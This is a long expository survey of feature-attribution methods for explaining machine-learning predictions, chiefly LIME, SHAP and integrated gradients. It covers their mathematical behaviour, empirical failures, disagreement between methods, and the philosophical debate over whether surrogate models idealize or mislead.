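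The choice of width matters for real data too. *s-LIME* (Gaudel et al., 2022) used the tabular version of LIME, whose default width is 0.75, to explain a wine classifier. At a width of 0.1, all the coefficients examined were zero, and at 100 the features ranked in a different order of importance. In *Regional Explanations* (2026), slightly changing the width reversed the sign of 20% of the coefficients on a set of German credit records. *Green LIME* (2025) notes that researchers still disagree about how to set the width, and that it is hard to choose a sensible one without already knowing the shape of the function.

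### What the image version returns for simple models

Garreau and Mardaoui studied what LIME returns for models simple enough that the correct explanation is obvious. They first proved that the coefficients settle near fixed values as the number of copies grows, and they gave an explicit formula for those values. When the kernel is very wide, the formula reduces to the difference of averages from the two-feature example.

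The proof does not guarantee that the usual 1,000 copies are enough. The number it requires grows with the seventh power of the number of superpixels and includes another factor of about 6 × 10²⁷ at the default width. But in the paper's experiments, the coefficients were already close to the predicted values with 1,000 copies.

Their first simple model is a shape detector, which outputs 1 if every pixel in a certain shape is brighter than a threshold and 0 otherwise. Suppose the image contains the shape and LIME blacks out superpixels. If the whole shape lies inside one superpixel, that superpixel gets a coefficient of 1 and the others get 0. If the shape spans p superpixels, with a wide kernel each of them gets about 1/2^(p−1) and the rest still get about 0. With p = 2 this is the AND function with equal weights, and the coefficients are again ½.

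This gives more reason to trust which patches LIME marks than to trust the size of their scores. When a shape spans five superpixels, each scores only 1/16, even though painting over any one of them switches the detector off. The score also halves when just a corner of the shape crosses into another superpixel. Differences in scores between two photographs may therefore reflect how the program divided them into superpixels.

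The other simple model is linear. It multiplies the brightness ξᵤ of each pixel u by a fixed number λᵤ and adds up the results. For any kernel width, the coefficient of superpixel j is then

βⱼ = Σ λᵤ · (ξᵤ − ξ̄ᵤ)

where the sum runs over the pixels in the superpixel and ξ̄ᵤ is the brightness that replaces ξᵤ when LIME paints the patch over. If the replacement is black, ξ̄ᵤ is 0 and the coefficient is exactly what the patch contributes to the output.

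The default replacement, a patch's own average, can give a very different result. Suppose a model adds up the brightness of all the pixels in a greyscale image. Replacing a patch with its average leaves the total unchanged, so every coefficient is 0 even though every pixel affects the output. As with exclusive-or, a user would be wrong to take the zeros to mean "irrelevant". Here, however, the linear surrogate fits the altered copies perfectly, so checking the fit would not reveal the problem.

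### Shapley values and integrated gradients

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used them to score features and called the method SHAP. One starts with no features, adds them one at a time in every possible order, and averages the change in the output when feature i arrives:

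φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

F is the set of all features, and the sum runs over every subset S that does not contain i. In SHAP, f(S) is the model's average output when only the values of the features in S are known. The scores add up to the difference between the actual output and the average output, which LIME's coefficients need not do. For an AND of three features, where "absent" means off, each feature has a Shapley value of ⅓, so the three add up to 1, while LIME with equal weights gives each one ¼. Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values add up this way while also giving absent features no credit and never lowering a feature's score when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. They also showed that LIME's regression returns Shapley values if it has no penalty and uses a particular set of weights. But a feature that matters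 can still get a Shapley value of zero, as both features do for exclusive-or at (1,1).

Integrated gradients works with slopes instead of altered copies, so it needs a model whose slopes a computer can calculate. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, choose a neutral baseline b, such as a black image, move in a straight line from b to the input x, and add up the slope of the output for each feature along the way:

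IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

The slope at the input can be misleading on its own. The function 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. Its slope at x = 2 is zero, but integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 gives x a score of 1. Integrated gradients scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, though they can differ from Shapley values. If the output is the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first number, while the Shapley values are ½ each. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective. They also argued that their method is the only one with certain desirable properties, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, point to counterexamples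 and offer corrected versions of the claim. For images, Garreau and Mardaoui compared LIME's top five patches with the five that have the largest summed integrated gradients. Of the patches picked by either method, both picked 99% for a network with one hidden layer, but only 35% for the much deeper InceptionV3.

### How people use and modify LIME now

LIME is still popular, though SHAP is at least as common. Of the 15 experts interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 8 had used SHAP, 7 LIME and 6 gradient-based methods such as integrated gradients. SHAP has a clearer lead in scientific work. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) found 56 papers that used explanations of models to form new scientific hypotheses, and 39 of them used SHAP, although "SHAP" was also one of the search terms. A guide for clinical researchers, *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026),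 recommends LIME for a quick list of what mattered most in one patient's prediction, but advises against it when users need consistent explanations of the model as a whole.

Two studies that report using LIME may have followed quite different procedures. Ribeiro and colleagues made 15,000 perturbed copies of each input in their experiments with simulated users. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) used 200, with ridge regression and a kernel width of 0.1.

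Researchers have also modified every step of the method. An early example, NormLIME, combines many local explanations into one explanation for each label (Ahern, Noack and colleagues, *NormLime*, 2020). Knab, Marton and colleagues list nearly 50 variants in *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025). They found no public code for about half of the work they covered, and many papers compared a new variant only with the original LIME, so it is hard to tell which variant is best, even for a single type of data.

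Much recent work changes how LIME makes the altered copies. Deleting random words often leaves ungrammatical text, and a model's response to such text may reveal little about how it handles ordinary sentences. *LIME-LLM* (2026) has a language model write fluent alternatives instead. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) adapts LIME to remove whole sentences. For photographs, *Inpainting Insights* (2026) replaces the painted-over patches with realistic image content.

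Other variants replace the linear model. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) fits a kind of decision tree. An older variant, QLIME, fits a quadratic function, which can represent exclusive-or exactly, as z₁ + z₂ − 2z₁z₂. But the effect of one feature then depends on the other, so a single score per feature can no longer summarize the explanation.

Making more copies may not help much. On all four benchmarks in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026), two newer methods for fitting short linear explanations had lower error with 100 samples than LIME had with 100,000. Even with unlimited samples, some error would remain because a linear model with five coefficients cannot match the original model exactly.

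*RoPE-LIME* (2026) changes which model LIME queries. Running a large commercial language model on hundreds of altered prompts is expensive, so the method takes the large model's answer to the original prompt and uses a smaller open model to estimate how likely that answer would be after each alteration. The linear surrogate then approximates the smaller model, so conclusions about the large model also require evidence that both models depend on the prompt in the same way.

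## Which inferences feature attributions support

People often use attributions to conclude that changing a feature with a high score would change the output, that the network does not use a feature with a score near zero, or that the scores reflect what the network learned. The evidence is different for each of these conclusions.

### Would changing the feature change the output?

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for any method that is both complete and linear, such as SHAP or integrated gradients, a positive score does not guarantee that the feature generally raises the model's prediction. *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals* explains its predictions with Shapley values and takes a positive score to mean that a feature generally raises the predicted risk,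 so this interpretation can be wrong.

A complete method is one whose scores add up to the change in output from the baseline:

Σ φⱼ = f(x) − (average of f over the baseline)

When a network's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a linear attribution method gives each feature the score it would get if that feature's function were the whole network.

Suppose that a bank's network rates loan applicants by income alone. An applicant earns $50,000, and the baseline is an income of zero. Completeness then fixes the score for income, which has to be the output at $50,000 minus the output at zero. The applicant wants to know whether earning slightly more would help. Here are four networks that the bank might be using:

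| Network | Output at $0 | Output at $50,000 | Score for income | Effect of earning slightly more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | Raises the output |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | Lowers the output |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | Raises the output |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | Lowers the output |

The score for income compares the applicant with someone who earns nothing, so it doesn't answer the applicant's question about someone who earns a little more. Network A's output rises steadily with income, while network B's rises faster, peaks just below $50,000 and then falls. Income scores 1 in both, so an applicant who sees only the score cannot tell which network the bank uses. Networks A and C might give identical outputs for every income between $45,000 and $55,000, even though income scores 1 in A and 0 in C.

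Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's problem as a statistical test. The user has some rule for turning scores into an answer, "raises" or "lowers", and the rule may involve tossing a coin. Its sensitivity is its lowest probability of being right about any network where the true answer is "raises". Its specificity is the same for "lowers". The theorem says that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Networks A and B have the same score, so the rule must output "raises" with the same probability p for both. It is then right about A with probability p and about B with probability 1 − p. A user who ignored the scores and tossed a coin would be right half the time about each network. The theorem's phrase "no better than random guessing" means that the rule cannot beat this coin toss in the worst case. It does not imply that users are wrong half the time about the networks people actually train.

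The theorem also assumes that at least part of the baseline lies outside the range of changes the user is asking about, as an income of zero does here. The networks must be flexible enough to behave one way near the input and another way further off, as ReLU networks of moderate size are. Finally, the theorem assumes that the user has no information except the scores.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether failures are rare in practice by training ten networks on each of eight datasets. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the scores had predicted the effect. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and methods based on the slope of the output at the input sometimes did much better on tables of data such as credit applications, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

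The theorem does not cover LIME, which does not have to be complete, but the experiments are evidence against relying on it blindly. They are weaker evidence about the standard image version, because Bilodeau and colleagues treated single pixels as features and added random noise to the input instead of painting over patches.

The theorem does not apply to some questions. If the model is linear, all of these methods give the right answer. If the change to the input is small enough, the slope at that input reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to the change. A user who can run the network may not need an attribution, since the bank can answer the applicant's question by entering a slightly higher income and looking at the result.

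Bilodeau and colleagues worked out how many runs this direct approach needs. Suppose that a user wants to know whether changing a feature by up to δ can change the output by at least ε, and that the output never changes more than L times as fast as the input. With n randomly chosen values, the test never raises a false alarm, and it finds a real effect with a probability of

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

For L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give a probability of about 92%. But the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels in a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that exceeding 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs.

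### Does the network use the feature?

A feature can matter even if its score is zero. Income has a score of zero in network C, although the network's output depends on income at $50,000. LIME can also give zeros to features that matter, as it did for exclusive-or and for the model that added up brightness. Yet people often conclude from a score near zero that a feature doesn't matter. Bilodeau and colleagues cite cancer-trial research by Liu and colleagues, who took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's measure of patient survival. Such a conclusion could affect who gets into a trial.

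Redundant features cause another problem. In *Do Explanations Explain?*, Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022) used an image network to generate small patches that had a chosen effect on its outputs, and placed them on a background of random noise. In one experiment, either of two patches was enough to produce the same output as both together. Removing one did not change the output, so a method that removed one patch at a time would give both a score of zero. Extremal Perturbation, which looks for the smallest region that preserves a prediction, tended to mark only one patch, so a user could wrongly conclude that the network ignored the other.

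The opposite mistake, giving credit to a feature that has no effect, is also common. In another experiment, Khakzar and colleagues generated 1,000 images with one patch that raised the output for a label and one "null" patch that had no effect on it, with or without the first patch present. They measured how much credit each method gave to the null patch (lower is better). DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values for neural networks, scored 1.03, integrated gradients scored 0.53, and Extremal Perturbation scored 0.05.

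This is a clear failure for a method meant to measure the effect of removing a patch. It is less clearly a failure for the plain gradient, which scored 0.84. The gradient measures the effect of small pixel changes, and slightly brightening one pixel in a patch may change the output even when removing the whole patch does not. Patches on random noise also differ greatly from the photographs people usually want to explain.

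A network can depend on a feature that carries no information about the label. In *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026), the simplest example is X₁ = Y − X₂, where Y is the quantity to predict and X₂ is unrelated to Y. Suppose a faulty scale shows a person's weight minus an error, and a sensor reports the error. If the person weighs 70 kg and the error is 2 kg, the scale shows 68 kg. A model can recover the weight perfectly by adding the two readings. It then gives both readings the same coefficient, even though the sensor reading alone carries no information about the person's weight.

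Statisticians call a feature like the sensor reading a suppressor variable. Haufe and colleagues think suppressors are common in real data. For example, blood pressure might help predict a disease unrelated to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model would use age to correct for this. Haufe and colleagues report that LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients all assign importance to suppressors.

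Whether the model "uses" the sensor depends on what "uses" means. If the sensor reading rises from 2 to 3 and the scale still shows 68, the output rises to 71. In reality, though, a larger error would have lowered the scale's reading to 67, and the output would have stayed at 70. A high score for the sensor correctly reflects the model's formula, but it does not show that heavier people have larger errors. Similarly, Haufe and colleagues warn that a high score for gender does not prove that a model bases its predictions on gender, because the model may be removing gender-related differences from its other inputs.

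### Do the scores reflect what the network learned?

If attributions depend on what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change them. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways, using saliency maps, which are images that show the score of each pixel. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and compared the new maps with the original. Second, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a new network until it had memorized more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

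Maps of the plain gradient changed substantially in both tests, as did those of GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to produce a coarse map. Some popular methods failed, including guided backpropagation, which computes gradients backwards through the network and sets negative ones to zero at each ReLU. Its maps barely changed even when all the weights were random, so they could not help diagnose faults in a particular network.

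When Adebayo and colleagues randomized a network's layers, the signs of the integrated gradients scores changed almost immediately, but a bird in the input image was still recognizable in the map after many layers had been randomized. The bird remained recognizable partly because the method multiplies the average slope for each pixel by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. For a white digit on a black background with a black baseline, every background pixel gets a score of zero whatever the weights are, so the map shows the digit's outline even if the network has not learned to recognize digits. Adebayo and colleagues also found that some saliency maps looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network.

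They did not test LIME. Its scores come from the network's outputs, so randomizing the weights should change them. But the outlines of its patches come from the colours in the photograph, not from the network. A marked region that fits a wolf's head is therefore no evidence that the network recognizes the head's shape.

Passing these tests is weak evidence for a method, because a program that used the weights only to generate random scores would also pass. Failing them is more serious, but the result can depend on the test images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images of several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these tasks guided backpropagation marked the right object and produced different maps for a random network, so it passed. The paper concludes that such tests give no reason to prefer the plain gradient to guided backpropagation. Guided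 backpropagation may have failed the earlier tests because many photographs have only one prominent object to mark.

The tests have also given different results outside image classification. In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) applied 12 attribution methods to networks that diagnose heart conditions from electrocardiograms. When they randomized one of the networks layer by layer, the correlation with the original maps fell quickly for every method, and to nearly zero for most. Some correlation remained for guided backpropagation and two methods based on plain gradients, even when the whole network was random.

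There is another way an explanation might miss what a network learned. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) asked whether a simple model that closely imitates a network also captures what makes the network good at its task. He trained a small network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear surrogate to the network's outputs. He measured success with R², the share of the variation in a quantity that a model accounts for, where 1 is perfect.

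The linear surrogate closely matched the network's outputs, with an R² of 0.92, but its R² on the actual costs was only 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network. An ordinary linear model trained directly on the costs reached 0.78. The surrogate had reproduced the network's errors, and because it was linear, it could not reproduce the curved relationships that made the network more accurate.

Fidelity can also stay the same while the network's predictions get worse. Eshbaugh trained another network to predict Californian house prices, using only data from the middle 80% of the income distribution. A linear surrogate matched this network with an R² of about 0.65 for both middle and high incomes. The network predicted prices much better than the surrogate for middle incomes, but did worse for high incomes, which it had not seen in training. So a user who checked only the fidelity would not have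 noticed that the network was less reliable for high incomes.

These experiments show that a high fidelity score is a poor reason to think a surrogate has captured why the network predicts well. However, they used small networks and a single surrogate for the whole dataset, so they do not show that LIME is wrong about why one customer got a high estimate.

### When explanations disagree

Different methods often give different explanations of the same prediction, which Krishna and colleagues named the disagreement problem in 2022. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) cites studies in which SHAP and LIME rarely agree. Arends and colleagues found that correlations between attribution maps ranged from 0.34 to 0.96 among methods that compare the input with a baseline, and were uniformly low between methods of different types.

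Retraining a network can also change its explanations. Arends and colleagues trained ten networks to classify electrocardiograms for each of nine diagnoses, using the same data but different random starting weights. All the networks classified well, but for most attribution methods, the average correlation between maps from different starting weights was only 0.41 to 0.65.

Attributions can also vary because the networks themselves differ. If two features are strongly correlated, one accurate network may rely mostly on the first and another on the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that under these conditions no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once, where "complete" means that it ranks every pair of features. A ranking that describes each network correctly has to change from one network to the next. Neighbouring points in an electrocardiogram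 are usually similar, so some of the variation that Arends and colleagues found may reflect real differences between their networks.

Schuster and Boge distinguish two kinds of robustness. An explanation is robust if several methods with the same goal agree on it, and if they do not also agree when the predictions or networks are clearly different. A method is robust if it gives similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for different cases. The condition for similar cases is

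d′(zᵢ, zⱼ) < ε ⇒ d(X(zᵢ), X(zⱼ)) < δ

Here zᵢ and zⱼ are two cases, each an input together with its output. X gives the explanation of each case, d′ measures the distance between cases, and d measures the distance between explanations. The thresholds ε and δ depend on the context.

Schuster and Boge argue that researchers should check each method on its own before comparing methods, because several methods might agree only because they share a fault. For example, two methods that mostly detect edges would produce similar maps of a bird, but researchers would learn little about the network from the similarity. The randomization tests check whether a method gives different explanations for different networks. Schuster and Boge also describe the opposite failure, in which a constant shift in the input data changed several kinds of saliency map although the predictions stayed the same.

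Agreement between attribution methods provides the strongest evidence when the methods are likely to make different mistakes. In the electrocardiogram study, GradientSHAP had a correlation of 0.96 with a smoothed form of integrated gradients. These two methods use very similar calculations, so their agreement provides little independent support for either.

Two attribution methods can disagree without either being wrong. For example, integrated gradients and Shapley values can divide the credit differently when a function outputs the smaller of two numbers, but each correctly calculates contribution under its own definition. Schuster and Boge therefore compare only methods with the same explanatory goal, but a goal stated only as "explain this prediction" is too vague to show whether two methods share it.

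Schuster and Boge's condition that similar cases receive similar explanations can also be too strict. The function max(0, x) has nearly the same output at −0.01 and 0.01, but its slope is 0 at the first point and 1 at the second. A method that reports the slope correctly must therefore explain these two similar cases quite differently. A lack of robustness is a useful warning sign, but it is doubtful that every explanation must be robust. They acknowledge that consistency does not guarantee correctness, and that nobody has yet measured how strongly their criteria correlate with correct explanations.

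People can also deliberately manipulate attributions, so a reassuring explanation from someone with an interest in the outcome needs an independent check.

### Testing an attribution against a stated question

Defenders of attribution methods accept many of these findings. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Nick Oh, 2024) argues that an approximate explanation can still contribute to scientific knowledge if researchers are open about its limits and test it for the specific task. On this view, an attribution can suggest a hypothesis, which researchers then test by other means.

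Some critics make similar recommendations. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that users should define their task precisely and then choose a method that addresses it directly. Haufe and colleagues want researchers to formally define a correct explanation before designing a method to produce one. They object that Ribeiro and colleagues never defined which features LIME should highlight, so the algorithm became the definition of importance.

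An attribution is easier to test when the question is precise. LIME marked the snow for the husky and wolf classifier, but "Is the snow important?" has no definite answer. A researcher can instead ask whether the classifier would still output "wolf" if grass replaced the snow, then edit a few dozen photographs and count how often the label changes. If it usually does, this is good evidence that the classifier relies on snow, however reliable LIME is in general.

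LIME is still useful here for choosing which patches to test. A photograph with 60 patches has about 10¹⁸ combinations of visible and hidden patches, too many to try. Hiding one patch at a time takes only 60 runs but can miss redundant features, such as two areas of snow that are each enough for the label "wolf". An attribution that often identifies the right patches saves work even if it is sometimes wrong, because the test will expose many of its mistakes.

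The test can mislead if the altered inputs are too unnatural, since a network may react to the alteration instead of the missing feature. Arends and colleagues tried to reduce this problem when they tested whether highly scored parts of an electrocardiogram mattered to the diagnosis. They replaced those parts, 1% of the recording at a time, with values interpolated from neighbouring points plus a little random noise, and measured how the network's performance changed. The attribution methods differed in how well they identified the parts that mattered.

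Oh's defence works best for scientists, who can discard a wrong explanation as a failed hypothesis. A doctor deciding on a patient's treatment today may have no time for further tests, and a rejected loan applicant usually cannot run the bank's network.

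## Whether a surrogate model idealizes a network or misleads about it

Some critics think a surrogate model cannot explain a network, however carefully people test and use it. A linear model with five coefficients does not work like a deep network, so a reason people find in the linear model may have nothing to do with why the network gave its output. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, calls this the rationalization objection. People rationalize when they give a plausible reason for a decision they made on other grounds.

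### The rationalization objection

In a 2021 article about health care, Babic and colleagues called explanations of this kind "fool's gold" that leaves people with "ersatz understanding". Fleisher thinks that a weaker claim is easier to defend, and states the objection like this:

1. A surrogate does not compute the same function as the network.
2. A surrogate is imperfectly faithful, so its outputs sometimes differ from the network's.
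3. An explanation with both of these features probably does not provide a significant degree of understanding.
4. Therefore, surrogates do not provide a significant degree of understanding.

Fleisher accepts the first two premises. Cynthia Rudin argued for the second in 2019, and Páez quotes her in *Axe the X in XAI*: "Explanations must be wrong." If a surrogate matched the network completely, people would no longer need the network. The 2025 survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* notes a further source of error in LIME, whose random sampling can produce a surrogate that behaves differently from the network.

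Rudin's argument works for surrogates of a whole network, but a local surrogate can be exactly right in its own area without making the network redundant. In the two-pixel network, the score for "bright" is exactly 12 × left + 3 × right for every image whose left pixel is at least as bright as the right one. This formula can't replace the network, because it gives the image (0, 1) a score of 3 when the network gives it 0. So the second premise is true of most surrogates but not all, and the main dispute is about the third.

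### Fleisher's comparison with scientific models

On Fleisher's account, a person understands why something happened if she grasps an explanation of it. The explanation consists of information about causal patterns, and she grasps it if she accepts this information and can use it. A causal pattern is a regularity in how changing one thing changes another, and it may hold only in some circumstances and have exceptions. Someone who knows that a classifier outputs "wolf" when an image contains snow, and who can use this to predict or change the label, therefore understands something about why it gave that label, even if she doesn't know what any neuron does.

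Scientists often use false models to find causal patterns. The van der Waals equation accounts for interactions between gas molecules, but people still use the ideal gas law, which leaves them out, because it is simpler and they know when it is close enough.

Fleisher's other example, a model of food sharing among vampire bats, is further from the truth. A bat that fails to find food may receive regurgitated blood from another bat, and biologists wanted to know how this behaviour could evolve. The model treats the bats as players in a repeated game in which each gains in the long run by returning favours. It falsely assumes that the population is infinite and that the bats reproduce asexually, but these assumptions remove other influences that would make the benefit of returning favours harder to see.

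Fleisher describes three benefits of such falsehoods. He treats these benefits as evidence, though not proof, that a falsehood is an idealization and not just a mistake.

| Benefit | In a scientific model | In LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Simplification: people can follow the model | The ideal gas law is easier to use than the van der Waals equation | A person could calculate the linear model's output with pen and paper |
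| Flagging: an obviously false value marks something that makes no difference | The ideal gas law sets the effect of molecular interactions to zero | The picture greys out the unimportant regions |
| Focusing: leaving out real influences makes one pattern easier to see | The bat model leaves out the effects of sexual reproduction | LIME concentrates on small changes to the input and ignores large ones |

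The bat model shows that a model can work very differently from its target, make imperfect predictions and still help people understand the target. However, the third premise is only that such explanations *probably* fail. Fleisher concedes that attribution methods often disagree, that people can manipulate them, and that successful uses may currently be rare. He concludes that there is no reason in principle to give up on surrogates, which could be true even if most current LIME explanations are poor.

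The comparison is weakest for flagging. Physicists have good reason to think that molecular interactions matter little at low pressure before they set their effect to zero. A LIME user reasons in the opposite direction, concluding that a region doesn't matter because it is grey. But LIME can give a score of zero to a feature that matters, as it does for exclusive-or. The user cannot tell from the picture whether a region is grey because it is irrelevant or because the linear model failed to capture its effect.

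Fleisher considers a related objection, that physicists can derive the ideal gas law as a special case of a more complex model, while nobody derives LIME's linear model from the network in this way. He replies that Strevens gives examples of flagging without such a derivation. The reply is fair, but users still need an independent reason to believe that a zero is harmless.

Whether LIME focuses on small changes depends on the version. The standard image version does not, because it typically paints over about half the patches in each copy of the image. Fleisher argues that a loan applicant benefits more from learning about a small change in income than about a drastic change in her other loans. His argument fits versions for tabular data better, if they use a narrow kernel.

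Fleisher considers the worry that a surrogate might be a just-so story, and replies that people also know about bat evolution and subatomic particles only through models. He would judge surrogates by the same standards as other models, such as how well they predict. This seems right, and claims about networks are easier to test than claims about bat evolution. But by those standards, each explanation needs its own evidence, and resembling an idealized model is not enough.

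### How Sullivan tells idealizations from deceptive explanations

In *SIDEs*, Sullivan similarly objects that Fleisher shows what attribution methods aim for, but not whether particular methods succeed. Her example of a failed idealization is a 2021 Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the modellers assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms spread much further. They later removed this assumption because it attributed too much of the pollution to farms.

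Sullivan's framework has four phases. An idealization succeeds if it meets the standards of every phase and the phases fit together.

The first phase is about purpose. Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME to help people decide whether to trust a model, but Sullivan points out that trust can mean different things. A patient may trust a doctor without understanding the diagnosis, while in other cases people trust a decision only if they understand the reasons for it. Purposes can also conflict. Suppose a bank's network rejected an applicant mainly because of her age. Advice to pay off a debt might help her get a loan next time, but it would mislead her if the bank presented the debt as the main reason for the rejection.

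Next, researchers need a recognized way of idealizing and a justification for using it. Sullivan's working hypothesis is that LIME and SHAP follow the minimalist approach, which distorts only what makes no difference. This approach has a long record of success in physics. Researchers in explainable AI have done very little work to establish which approach they follow or why it suits their purpose.

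The third phase turns the ideal into a rule that researchers can test. *SIDEs* considers three rules, where b is the network, e is the surrogate, X is the set of input features, and Iₑ is the set of features that the surrogate treats as irrelevant:

| Rule | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Map | b(x) = e(x) for every x | The surrogate and the network give the same output for every input |
| Elimination | b(X − Y) = b(X) for every Y ⊂ Iₑ | Removing supposedly irrelevant features, in any combination, leaves the network's output unchanged |
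| Prob | P(rule(x)) > t | One of the other rules holds with a probability above some threshold t |

Sullivan concludes that LIME and SHAP fail the map rule. In the tests she cites, the best method approached only 85% agreement with the network, and LIME often scored lower. She thinks even an 80% threshold may be too low for a strong causal claim.

Failing the map rule is weak evidence against LIME, which is only meant to be accurate near one input. The ideal gas law would fail the rule too, because its predictions are poor at high pressure. The elimination rule is a better test because it checks whether the unmarked features made any difference, which is what the user wants to know.

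Exclusive-or shows why this rule covers every combination of features. LIME's zeros at (1,1) pass the test when both features are removed, because the output stays the same, but fail when only one is removed, because the output changes.

A photograph has too many combinations of patches to test them all, but researchers can test a random sample, which amounts to using the prob version of the rule. Sullivan knew of no experiment that tested elimination. The electrocardiogram study by Arends and colleagues altered the parts with high scores, but this rule requires altering the parts with low scores.

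The last phase concerns the explanation shown to the user. The ideal gas law works well partly because physicists know where it departs from the truth, whereas loan applicants usually know much less about LIME. Sullivan therefore wants user studies to test whether people understand what an explanation is for and recognize its limits. A surrogate that passes the other phases can still fail here, for example if a company shows people only explanations they will find agreeable.

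*SIDEs* finds widespread idealization failure in LIME and SHAP, assuming that they are minimalist. Sullivan bases this verdict on a review of other people's experiments. She suggests that the methods might do better under a different approach, in which people use LIME, SHAP and other methods together. Chemists do this with two models of chemical bonds that make incompatible assumptions, because each captures something that the other misses. Using several methods would also make manipulation harder, since attacks designed for LIME did not work on SHAP, although attacks designed for SHAP did affect LIME. But nobody has a good rule for combining explanations that conflict, and several explanations at once can confuse people. Sullivan thinks that this approach may be useful only to engineers who audit models.

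### Páez on toy models and the word "explanation"

Páez doubts that surrogates are idealizations in either of the usual senses. Scientists use Galilean idealizations to make a calculation manageable, and plan to remove them once they have better methods. But adding all the missing detail back to a surrogate would produce the network that people could not understand in the first place.

Aristotelian idealizations, which include Strevens's minimalist kind, keep only the factors that made a difference. Páez argues that there should be just one correct set of these factors. Surrogates don't meet this condition, because many can be equally accurate while using different features. Computer scientists call this the Rashomon effect.

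The Rashomon effect shows that accuracy on the available data may not be enough to choose between surrogates, but researchers can collect more data from the network. Suppose everyone in a bank's records with a high income also has large savings. One surrogate uses income, another uses savings, and both match the network on every record. A researcher can enter a high income with no savings into the network and see which surrogate still matches it.

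*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes this point more generally. It treats an explanation as a surrogate model used to answer a chosen set of causal questions about a system. If two incompatible surrogates give the same answers to those questions, both do equally well, though they may differ on other questions.

Sometimes more than one answer is correct. If either of two patches of snow is enough for the label "wolf", there are two smallest sets of features that produce the label. The same thing happens outside machine learning, for example when either of two sparks would have been enough to start a fire, so it is not a good reason to deny that surrogates can be idealizations.

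Páez himself thinks a simple surrogate is like a toy model in science, a very simple model that gives people a basic understanding of something complicated. The surrogate is valuable because it helps people use the network and predict what it will do. He requires the surrogate to approximate the network reasonably well and wants user studies to confirm that people understand it.

He prefers surrogates for whole networks, such as short lists of rules and small decision trees. In one of his examples, researchers extracted a tree from an opaque model that sorted patients into high and low risk of type 2 diabetes. People who used the tree answered more questions correctly about which groups were at risk than people who used a list of rules.

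Another of his examples is less convincing. A rule for deciding whether to release defendants before trial used only their age and whether they had previously failed to appear in court. It performed as well as an opaque model with 64 features. But the researchers built the rule from court records, so its success does not show that the opaque model relied on the same two features. The example better supports Rudin's recommendation to use a simple model in the first place.

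Páez thinks local methods such as LIME are not enough on their own, because they identify which features mattered to one prediction but not why. In *Axe the X in XAI*, he cites a study in which saliency maps did little to help people anticipate an image network's output for new images. But the evidence for general rules is mixed. In another study he cites, rules helped people identify the deciding factor in a system's advice but not predict its advice in new situations.

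Páez also argues there that what explainable AI calls an explanation is not a scientific explanation. On traditional accounts, everything in a scientific explanation must be true, and surrogates are not entirely true of the network. On Carl Hempel's account, for example, a scientist explains an event by deducing it from general laws and particular facts. Erasmus and colleagues suggested that a network's weights could serve as the laws. Páez replies that the weights describe only one network, so they lack the generality of laws.

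He adds that nobody can verify the weights in the hidden layers, since many different settings would predict equally well. This is less persuasive, because anyone who has the network's file can read the weights, even if nobody can work them out from the outputs.

Páez would therefore prefer the name "understandable AI". But he admits that some theories of explanation do not require laws or physical processes. One is James Woodward's theory, which is about what would happen if things were different. Fleisher uses this theory to define causal patterns, so he and Páez disagree less than their terminology suggests. Both judge a surrogate by what people can do with it. Dropping the word "explanation" does not answer the rationalization objection, because that objection is about understanding.

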